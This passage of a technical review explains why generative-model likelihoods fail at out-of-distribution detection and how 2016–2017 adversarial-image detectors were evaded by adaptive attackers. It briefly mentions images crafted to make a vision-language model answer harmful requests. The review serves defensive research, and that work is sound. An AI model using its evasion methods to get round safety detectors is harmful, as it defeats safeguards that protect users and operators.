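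where $h_i$ is the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to value $i$, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of that value in the two datasets. Near a peak, the log-likelihood curves downwards and $h_i$ is negative. If the unfamiliar images also have lower variance, each product is positive and their average likelihood is higher.

Even a one-dimensional standard normal distribution can give unfamiliar inputs a higher average log density than its own samples. Its own samples average −1.42, while inputs with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −1.04 because they stay closer to the peak. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the gap of 0.375 adds up to 1,152.

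CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar mean pixel values, but the variances of the three colour channels, summed over all pixels, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. In the constant-volume model, the approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever values the trained weights take, apart from degenerate cases. It also explains the asymmetry, because swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the predicted difference in likelihood.

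The authors call the approximation crude, and it does not strictly apply to ordinary Glow, but they confirmed one of its predictions on that model. Making pictures greyer, which lowers their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Similarly, a density threshold failed to flag the sensor stuck near zero in the earlier numerical example because all its readings lay close to the peak.

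### Typical sets

The model never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high likelihood. This can happen because, in many dimensions, a region can have high density but contain little of the total probability. A Gaussian is a simple example.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so the distance is usually close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The log density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so it is about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, which means the density is higher by a factor of about $10^{667}$. Samples still practically never fall near the origin, because there is so little volume there. Doubling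 the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{3072}$, and the larger volume further out more than makes up for the lower density.

The shell where the samples lie is a typical set, meaning the points whose log density is close to the distribution's average. If the origin stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density and passes a density threshold, but it fails a typicality test because its log density is 1,536 nats above the average. The standard deviation of the samples' log density is only about 39 nats.

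*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that computes the average log-likelihood of a batch of images and flags the batch if the result is too far from the training average in either direction. The developers set the threshold using batches of normal images kept out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten.

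The test cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are similar to those of the training images. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped so closely that no threshold could separate them. The test also requires every image in a batch to come from the same source. A classifier usually has to accept or reject images one at a time, and a two-sided likelihood test gives weaker results on single images.

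### Correcting for background and complexity

Other researchers kept the likelihood but subtracted the part that has little to do with a picture's subject. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with a problem in genetics, where a classifier of bacterial DNA has to recognise sequences from species missing from its training data. They noticed that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, a general statistic that is of little use for identifying the species. The share of black background pixels played a similar role in images, and its correlation with the likelihood was 0.85 under a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on Fashion-MNIST.

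A hypothetical example shows how the background can dominate. Suppose a model of clothing gives each background pixel a log-likelihood of −0.1 and each garment pixel −3. A picture of a shirt with 400 background pixels and 384 garment pixels has a total log-likelihood of −1,192. A handwritten digit has 640 background pixels and 144 ink pixels. Even if the model gives each ink pixel a much lower log-likelihood of −5, the digit's total is −784, so it counts as more normal than the shirt.

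The remedy is a second model that captures only the background statistics. Ren and colleagues trained it on copies of the training data with a share of the values randomly replaced, usually 10–20%, which destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

and a low value is suspicious. If the background model in the example gives −0.1 to background pixels and −4 to all others, the background cancels out. The shirt then scores +384 and the digit −144, which is the right order.

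The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting MNIST digits with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for detecting SVHN images with a model trained on CIFAR-10. For DNA, the AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755. The background model's settings came from tests on other anomalous data, such as greyed CIFAR-10 images, so the method benefited from some knowledge of what to look for. *Resultant* (2024) points out that the ratio is not guaranteed to beat the plain likelihood. It helps when the background model gives anomalous images a higher average log-likelihood than normal ones.

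In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They found that simple pictures, which compress to small files, also get high likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image had a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

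Their score is the number of bits per dimension the model assigns to an image minus the number a compressor needs. If the compressor needs fewer bits, a general-purpose method describes the image better than one tuned to the training data, which suggests that the image comes from a different source. The compressor works like another density model, with density $2^{-\text{length}}$, so this score is also a likelihood ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) makes this connection explicit and describes both methods as comparisons with a stand-in for the unknown distribution of anomalous data.

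The table gives AUROCs for single images under PixelCNN++ models of CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues reported the background-model figure. Serrà and colleagues reported the others and used the FLIF compressor for the complexity correction.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.083 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| Likelihood far from average in either direction | 0.832 | 0.414 | 0.540 |
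| Ratio to a background model | 0.931 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Complexity correction | 0.929 | 0.776 | 0.535 |

The remedies fix the best-known case of the problem, but the two with reported figures do little better than chance on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs resemble the training images and some of its classes are related to the training classes. But with Glow instead of PixelCNN++, the complexity correction reached an AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100. The correction's performance also depends on the compressor. For MNIST digits under a Glow model of Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000. A developer without examples of the anomalies would have no direct way to tell which compressor to use.

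### What a flow learns from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers of flows to explain why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood. A coupling layer raises the likelihood when it can accurately predict one part of the image from the rest. The standard design splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in any photograph, and a layer that has learned this predicts pixels in photographs of house numbers as well as in photographs of trucks.

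Kirichenko and colleagues then made prediction harder by having each layer predict the whole top or bottom half of the image from the other half. The later layers of a network trained on clothing still completed digits almost perfectly, which such a network should not be able to do. The earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other, and the later ones decoded it. The researchers call this co-adaptation.

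Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers made these shortcuts harder to learn, and a sufficiently narrow flow no longer gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Training a flow on high-level image features instead of pixels also improved detection. Some of the properties that let a flow generate sharp images can therefore make it a worse detector.

The same flows could separate the datasets when the researchers explicitly trained them to give one a high likelihood and the other a low one. Ordinary training only rewards a high likelihood on the training images, and many different models can give those images the same likelihood while distributing the remaining probability differently over everything else.

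### Is the model wrong, or the rule?

The typical-set explanation implies that a good model of CIFAR-10 might be right to give house numbers a high density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) took this view in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* and argued that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) disagreed in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argued that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so its density there should be zero and the model must be wrong.

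The error can be tiny by the usual measures. Suppose there are a million normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 anomalous ones that never occur. A model moves slightly more than 1% of the probability from the normal images to the anomalous ones, so each normal image has a probability just under 0.99 in a million and each anomalous one just over 1 in a million. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only about 0.01 nats, from −13.816 to −13.826, and about 99% of the model's generated images are still normal. But the model fails as a detector because it gives every anomalous image a higher likelihood than every normal one. Zhang and colleagues think this could happen with real datasets, because there are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones.

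An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), made a similar point by fitting a single normal curve, which was too simple a model, to one-dimensional data. The curve peaked at 0, a value highly atypical of the data.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, the typical sequences of many independent flips have about 75% heads. The all-heads sequence is not among them, although it is the single most probable one. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable, so neither size nor total probability is a reason to reject all heads. On this view, the typicality test works because it happens to correct an error in the models, which give some unfamiliar images too high a likelihood.

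The experiments that explicitly trained models to give anomalous images a low likelihood support the view that model error causes the problem on these datasets. Zhang and colleagues repeated them with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of normal images stayed high. A better model therefore exists within the same family, but ordinary training does not find it. The fix requires examples of the anomalies, which a detector is supposed to work without.

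The same paper proves that better modelling cannot solve the general problem, because for any score computed from a single input, some other distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. Suppose normal inputs are pairs of numbers from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and a fault moves each pair onto the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. The faulty data form a line instead of a round cloud, but their densities under the true model are distributed exactly as before, so a density threshold does no better than guessing.

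### Changing coordinates and the 1994 rule

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give another reason why a perfect model may not be enough. An input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes their densities.

Suppose a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. A reading of 0.2 has density 0.4 and a reading of 0.8 has density 1.6, so 0.2 is more suspicious. If an engineer records $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere, and a density threshold cannot distinguish between readings. If the engineer records $x^4$, the densities for the same two readings become 12.5 and 0.78, so 0.8 is more suspicious. The sensor, the data and the probability of every event are the same in all three cases.

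Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a positive density on a convex space, some invertible change of coordinates will produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, another such change can swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly without altering the overall distribution. Typicality tests also rely on density, so they have the same weakness. Pixel values are one arbitrary way of recording a scene, and camera settings and image processing have already altered them.

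Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with a true density of zero still has zero density after any such change of coordinates, so a perfect model would detect house numbers in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the pictures makes every density positive. Neither side can test its assumption on real photographs. The positive-density case is more relevant to a detector in use, since trained models spread some probability over all possible images.

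The density threshold of 1994 also depends on the choice of coordinates. The Bayes rule behind it compares the density of normal inputs with a flat density for novel ones, but novel readings that are spread evenly over $x$ are not spread evenly over $x^4$. The ratio of the two densities stays the same, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. In the sensor example, the density of novel inputs divided by that of normal ones is 2.5 at 0.2 and 0.625 at 0.8, whichever version the engineer records. The rule is therefore sound as a comparison between two stated distributions, but a threshold on the normal density alone is correct only in coordinates where novel inputs are evenly spread.

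Novel images spread evenly over all pixel values would be random noise, which the models Serrà and colleagues tested detected perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Pictures of house numbers are not spread evenly, and likelihood ratios do better on them because a background model or a compressor represents unfamiliar pictures more realistically than noise does.

### Diffusion models and the position in 2026

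Much recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) explains that most diffusion-based detectors rely on reconstruction. They add noise to a scan, let a model of healthy anatomy remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. If the model fills in healthy tissue where there was a tumour, the difference is large. Other detectors skip the reconstruction and use the noising process. *EigenScore* (2025) bases its score on covariance in a diffusion model, and *DUO* (2026) uses two readouts from such a model.

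Reconstruction can also show where an anomaly is. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, generative models located the abnormal regions that had caused another system to fail at outlining the liver in scans. Knowing the location is useful to a radiologist even if the detector is not the most accurate available.

Another approach still uses likelihood, but computes it from features instead of pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the hidden features of an image classifier to test whether the failures come from density estimation in general or from the pixel representation. The earlier success of flows trained on high-level features suggests that pixels are at least part of the problem. However, using features only changes the representation,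 and anomalies may not have a low density in the new one.

A low pixel likelihood is still not a reliable sign that a picture is unfamiliar. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) warns that flows can give anomalous data a higher likelihood than their training data, and that even perfect density estimation does not guarantee good detection. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes likelihood ratios as much more effective but not a full solution, because they require identifying the background statistics and training a model of them. Diffusion models still need such assumptions, because the proof by Zhang and colleagues applies to every detector that tests one input at a time.

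## The first detectors for adversarial images and their re-evaluation in 2017

Before the problem with house numbers came to light in 2018, researchers had already tried simpler statistics on deliberately altered images. In 2016 and early 2017, seven papers proposed ten detectors for adversarial images, and several reported detecting nearly all such images. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. One of the earliest is simple enough to work through in full, and the reason it failed is unusually clear.

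### Coefficients that normal images barely use

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which breaks data into patterns called principal components and ranks them by how much of the variance each accounts for. Any image can then be described by a list of coefficients, one per component. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, photographs differ mainly in broad patterns of light and dark and very little in fine detail, so the broad patterns rank highest.

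The detector computes its score in four steps:

1. Subtract the average training image, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the training data and factor it as $C = U \Sigma U^{\mathsf T}$. The columns $u_j$ of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_j$ of $\Sigma$ are their variances, from largest to smallest.
3. Whiten the image, which means dividing each coefficient by its usual spread: $z_j = u_j^{\mathsf T} x / \sqrt{\lambda_j}$.
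4. Take the variance of the last entries of $z$, which belong to the lowest-ranked components. A high variance is suspicious.

Whitening makes small changes stand out if they go in an unusual direction. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have one component for their shared brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another for the contrast between them, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If an attacker brightens both pixels by 0.03, the first coefficient changes by 0.042, or about 0.1 after whitening. If the attacker instead brightens one and darkens the other by 0.03, the second coefficient also changes by 0.042, but this becomes 2.1 after whitening, about twenty times as large as the first change.

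Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64-pixel images. They used the coefficients from the 700th of 784 onwards for MNIST, from the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and from the 10,000th of 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet. One attack was the fast gradient sign method with a single step of 10/255, and the other took repeated steps of 1/255. They kept an adversarial image only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong class a probability above 50%. The table shows the AUROC.

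| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They also tried to defeat their own detector, which few designers did at the time. They repeated the iterative attack, this time requiring the score to stay within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The constrained attack produced no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They did not run this test on Tiny-ImageNet.

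Hendrycks and Gimpel took these failures as a sign that it is difficult to give adversarial images a normal score. But they warned that future attacks might bypass each of their detectors, and suggested combining several so that an attacker would have to make more conspicuous changes.

### The border pixels of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST, even with their own, stronger attack. Adversarial and natural digits had similar coefficients on the high-ranked components and very different ones on the low-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner then looked for the cause.

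The digits in MNIST are centered, so most pixels near the border are 0 in nearly every image. Because these pixels barely vary, PCA places them in the lowest-ranked components. The last 74 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. Ordinary attacks change pixels all over the image, including the border, and leave faint grey marks where natural images are completely black.

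Nearly everything the detector measured on MNIST came from this region, since 74 of its roughly 85 coefficients belong to those empty components. A component with $10^{-30}$ of the variance has a standard deviation $10^{15}$ times smaller than the overall spread of the data, so whitening turns even a faint mark on the border into an enormous number. Division by almost zero probably explains the MNIST scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported, in which every fast-gradient-sign image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

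A much simpler detector could have used the same signal by flagging any digit with grey pixels at the border. It would work against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but the border has nothing to do with why the classifier makes mistakes, so an attacker who knows about the detector can leave those pixels alone and change the others.

This argument also applies beyond the border. The score depends only on the low-ranked coefficients, so an image altered only along the high-ranked components has exactly the same score as the original. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images of this kind. Hendrycks and Gimpel had not found them because their search was too weak.

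Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already noticed the same weakness in one of their own detectors. They applied PCA to the hidden features of an ImageNet classifier and found that some adversarial images had low-ranked coefficients 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A detector based on these coefficients was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because the low-ranked components have almost no influence on the classification, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the extreme values and still fool the classifier.

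Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had tried to turn the idea into a defence by showing the classifier only the first few components. If attacks depended on the low-ranked ones, the classifier should have become much harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers for MNIST. The most robust used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same kind of network with all 784. However, it was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network (the standard type for images). When they combined the reduction with a convolutional network, it gave no extra protection.

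### Two different results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs have no empty border. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on them between the coefficients of natural and adversarial images, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 92.8%. Both results can be right because the experiments used different attacks and statistics.

The Carlini–Wagner attack in the 2017 study searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and its average L2 distortion on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network was 0.169. In another experiment in the 2016 paper, an iterative attack with the same step size had an average distortion of 0.43. The fast gradient sign method with a step of 10/255 changes 3,072 values by 0.039 each, a distortion of about 2.2. If these changes are spread over the components in similar proportions, the variance they add grows with the square of the distortion.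 The iterative attack would then add about 6 times as much variance as the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the fast gradient sign method about 165 times as much. This fits the perfect detection of the fast gradient sign method and the weaker detection of the iterative attack.

The statistics also differed: Carlini and Wagner averaged the absolute size of each coefficient over many images, without whitening, while Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the variance of many whitened coefficients within a single image, which may pick up a faint effect that the averages miss. The 2017 study gives no AUROC for the original score on CIFAR-10, so it does not show exactly how much of the 92.8% would remain under the stronger attack. The MNIST result is more conclusive because it shows what caused the signal.

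### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers to propose detectors for adversarial examples and tested all ten detectors in the same way. Three detectors used an additional neural network or an additional output, three used PCA, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten, even on request, so they rebuilt those detectors from the descriptions.

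Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with classifiers that were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate. All the attacks were targeted, and each detector faced up to three attackers with different levels of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker used the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, and a detector that failed this test would also fail the others. The perfect-knowledge attacker had to fool the classifier and the detector together, so Carlini and Wagner designed a separate search objective for each detector that needed one. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the detector on separate data, attacked the copy, and relied on the same images fooling the original.

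They measured robustness by the average L2 distortion of successful attacks. A detector that cannot stop an attack might still be useful if it forces the attacker to make visible changes. Without a detector, the average distortion was 2.05 for MNIST and 0.169 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.169 changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. A detector could therefore double the required distortion on CIFAR-10 without making the attack visible.

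Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker who did not try to evade them. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a substantial difference only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, every detector let through adversarial images that looked the same as the originals.

The most obvious objective for an attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was. For example, a detector based on random changes to the network still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first adaptive attack, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time.

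### Networks trained to recognise attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate adversarial images and train a network to recognise them. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs, which provides the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. They trained a normal network, generated adversarial examples against it, and then trained a second network on two thirds normal and one third adversarial images.

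On MNIST, the extra class caught at least 99.8% of fast-gradient-sign images at the distortions tested. It also caught 83.8% of images from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of pixels. The false positive rate was 0.5%, and accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. An extra class trained only on fast-gradient-sign images caught just 9.6% of JSMA images, while one trained on JSMA images caught at least 77% of fast-gradient-sign images.

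They also tried an extra class on Android malware, where the attacker changes features of a program instead of pixels. The extra class did not reduce the success of JSMA attacks, but the attacker had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial, without changing the classifier. This detector was more than 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When they altered the adversarial images a second time to fool it, it still flagged all of them. However, the detector was very sensitive to the size of the change. When trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of 0.03 per pixel value, it flagged 99.97% of adversarial images with changes of that size and 100% with larger ones, but only 0.3% when the changes were 0.01. It had learned to recognise a particular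 amount of distortion, which the attacker chooses.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the hidden features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector was more than 80% accurate on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images for every static attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

They also tested an adaptive attack. At some settings, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier was right less than 30% of the time. They then retrained the detector against attacks that kept adapting to it, which raised its accuracy to more than 70% at every setting. On a balanced test set, that still means up to three mistakes in every ten images.

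Li and Li replaced their abandoned detector with one that uses statistics from the classifier's convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies many small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of values. Li and Li summarised each grid by its extremes, quartiles and PCA coefficients, and passed the results through a cascade of simple classifiers, one per layer. The detector was 90.7% accurate on adversarial ImageNet images for one network and 83.4% for another. They expected it to resist gradient-based attacks because the statistics are not smooth functions of the image. This makes it harder for an attacker to find images that evade the detector, but such images may still exist.

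The table compares these results with the 2017 re-evaluation. The last column gives the average L2 distortion that the perfect-knowledge attacker needed.

| Detector | Designers' result | Static Carlini–Wagner attack | Distortion needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 83.8–100% detected on MNIST, 0.5% false positives | 98.5% detected on MNIST | 2.26 on MNIST, up from 2.05 |
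| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Over 99% accuracy on three datasets | 98% accuracy on MNIST | 2.31 on MNIST, up from 2.05 |
| Network on hidden features (Metzen and colleagues) | Over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, 28% false positives | 0.227 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.169 |
| Filter statistics (Li and Li) | 90.7% accuracy on ImageNet | First stage: 56% detected on CIFAR-10, 40% false positives | Not tested, as the static attack was enough |

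The first two detectors did well against the static attack on MNIST because Carlini and Wagner had retrained them on images from that attack. On CIFAR-10, the same approach detected 70% of attacks with a false positive rate of 40%. On MNIST, the perfect-knowledge attacker beat both detectors every time, with only slightly more distortion than it took to fool an unprotected network.

Keeping the trained detector secret did not help much either. When the attacker and the defender each trained the extra-class network on a different half of the data, 98% of the attacks still transferred. Their average distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for transfer between unprotected networks.

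Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector by Metzen and colleagues without hardening it against adaptive attacks, so their result does not apply to the hardened version. They also report false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the full cascade by Li and Li, but their description of how its stages combine differs from Li and Li's. The first-stage figures in the table are easier to interpret and are not far above chance.

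Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from additional networks were the least effective. Such a detector is a classifier with two classes instead of ten, and small changes can mislead it as they do the original. Some of the other approaches did somewhat better. Kernel density estimates helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and random changes to the network raised the distortion needed for an attack on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, though the images still looked unaltered. A two-sample test on batches missed the stronger attack, and blurring didn't help once the attacker accounted for it.

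### Three detectors at once

Several detectors that are each easy to evade might be harder to evade together. If three detectors each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They combined Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' network on hidden features, and Reuben Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector. The combination flagged an image if any of the three did.

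An attacker who knew about all three could still evade them. The average distortion rose from 0.11 on the unprotected network to 0.18 with the combination. Spread evenly over the image, that is an increase from about 0.002 to 0.003 per value, and people could not see the difference.

He and colleagues suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so that an image made to evade one would often evade the others. They made adversarial images against each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

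| Images built to evade | Also evade Gong | Also evade Metzen | Also evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The highest figures are less informative because the kernel density detector already failed on CIFAR-10. The 43% and 51% between the two learned detectors are better evidence. One detector takes pixels as input and the other takes hidden features, yet around half of the images made to fool one also fooled the other.

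Warren He and colleagues found a similar weakness in defences whose components were designed to work together. One such defence, for MNIST, combines a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, and treats disagreement between them as suspicious. The attacker could make the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit, but had to increase the distortion by 81%, to 2.50.

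Hendrycks and Gimpel had hoped that combining detectors would force attackers to make conspicuous changes. In these tests the changes got larger but were still too small to make the attacks obvious.

### Standards for testing, and a detector from 2025

Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations for anyone proposing a new defence:

- Test it against the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method and JSMA are not enough on their own.
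- Show that an attacker who knows everything about the defence still fails.
- Report detection rates and false positive rates, including at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.
- Use more than MNIST, since results there often do not carry over to CIFAR-10.
- Release the source code.

The recommendation about false positives matters because accuracy alone can be misleading. On a balanced test set, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 80% of normal images is 60% accurate too. The first could be useful as an extra check, but the second would be unusable.

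By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found these tests too weak and concluded that no automatic procedure could replace an attack designed and tuned for each defence.

Researchers are still developing detectors based on image statistics. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from each image and passes them to a small classifier. Nine describe the image's frequency spectrum, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. The detector needs no access to the network it protects, and its designers can see which statistics influenced a decision.

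The best version, which uses decision trees, was 99.5% to 99.85% accurate when the training and test images came from the same attack. Yang and colleagues also trained on one attack and tested on another, which addresses the problem Grosse and Gong had found. Accuracy was usually above 90% but fell to 86.2% in the worst case. They then tested images designed to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker could change the image without limit and 86.8% when changes were limited to 16/255, so smaller changes were again harder to detect.

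Yang and colleagues follow some of the 2017 recommendations. They test against projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and they use photographs from ImageNet. However, the attacks in the main results are not designed to evade the detector by keeping the 51 numbers normal, although the paper cites the 2017 study and acknowledges that attackers had evaded earlier detectors in this way.

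The main results also give accuracy, AUROC and F1 on balanced test sets, but no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Even if a detector had 99.7% accuracy on a balanced test set, with its errors split evenly between clean and adversarial inputs, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real when 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial.

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument as well, but it does not cover an adaptive attacker. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of 51 numbers for an image $x$, and let $x'$ be an adversarial version. Their first theorem states that

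$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert^2 \ge \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in two of the numbers, high-frequency energy and gradient entropy. This is true of any two images, because the total squared change is at least as large as the part due to two of the terms. It doesn't give a minimum size for $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$, and an adaptive attacker would try to keep both close to zero.

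Their second theorem assumes that the overall change is large enough and constructs a linear rule that separates $x$ from $x'$. The rule depends on both images, so it can differ from pair to pair. A detector needs a single rule that works for all images, including new ones, without the original for comparison.

Other recent designers do report tests against adaptive attacks. In *One Stone, Two Birds*, Zhang et al. use a measure of the difference between distributions to separate clean from adversarial images, then remove noise from the adversarial ones before classifying them. They report better accuracy than earlier defences on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Their code is public.

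## Testing a batch of images instead of a single one

The 2017 paper that gave a classifier an extra class for adversarial images also proposed a way to detect attacks without any retraining. Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test, which judges whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They compared images known to be normal with a batch of recent inputs to the classifier, so an alarm applies to the whole batch.

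Pooling many images can reveal a change that is too faint to see in any one of them. If an attack shifts a measurement by a third of its normal spread, a single image provides very little evidence of the shift. The average over 50 images has a spread about seven times smaller, so the same shift is more than twice the average's normal spread.

### Do adversarial examples need a different distribution?

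For each class, Grosse and colleagues distinguished the real distribution of inputs, the distribution that the classifier learned from its training data, and the distribution of adversarial examples. They argued that the last two must differ. An altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, so it fits the real distribution of 3s. But if adversarial examples also followed the learned distribution, the classifier would label them correctly, and it doesn't. A test with enough examples should therefore find the difference.

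This argument is not enough to justify the test. The test never uses the learned distribution, which exists only implicitly in the classifier's weights. It compares the suspicious inputs with training images, which come from the real distribution, and according to the argument, adversarial examples fit that distribution.

The same conclusion follows more simply from error rates. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 re-evaluation misclassified 8.5% of natural photographs. Suppose it misclassifies every image that an attack produces. If each image has one correct label, the set of images that the network misclassifies contains 8.5% of natural photographs and 100% of adversarial ones, so the two distributions are far apart. However, a defender needs the correct label to check whether an image belongs to this set, and a defender who had the correct labels would not need a classifier. The defender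 has to look for some other difference, which may be much harder to detect.

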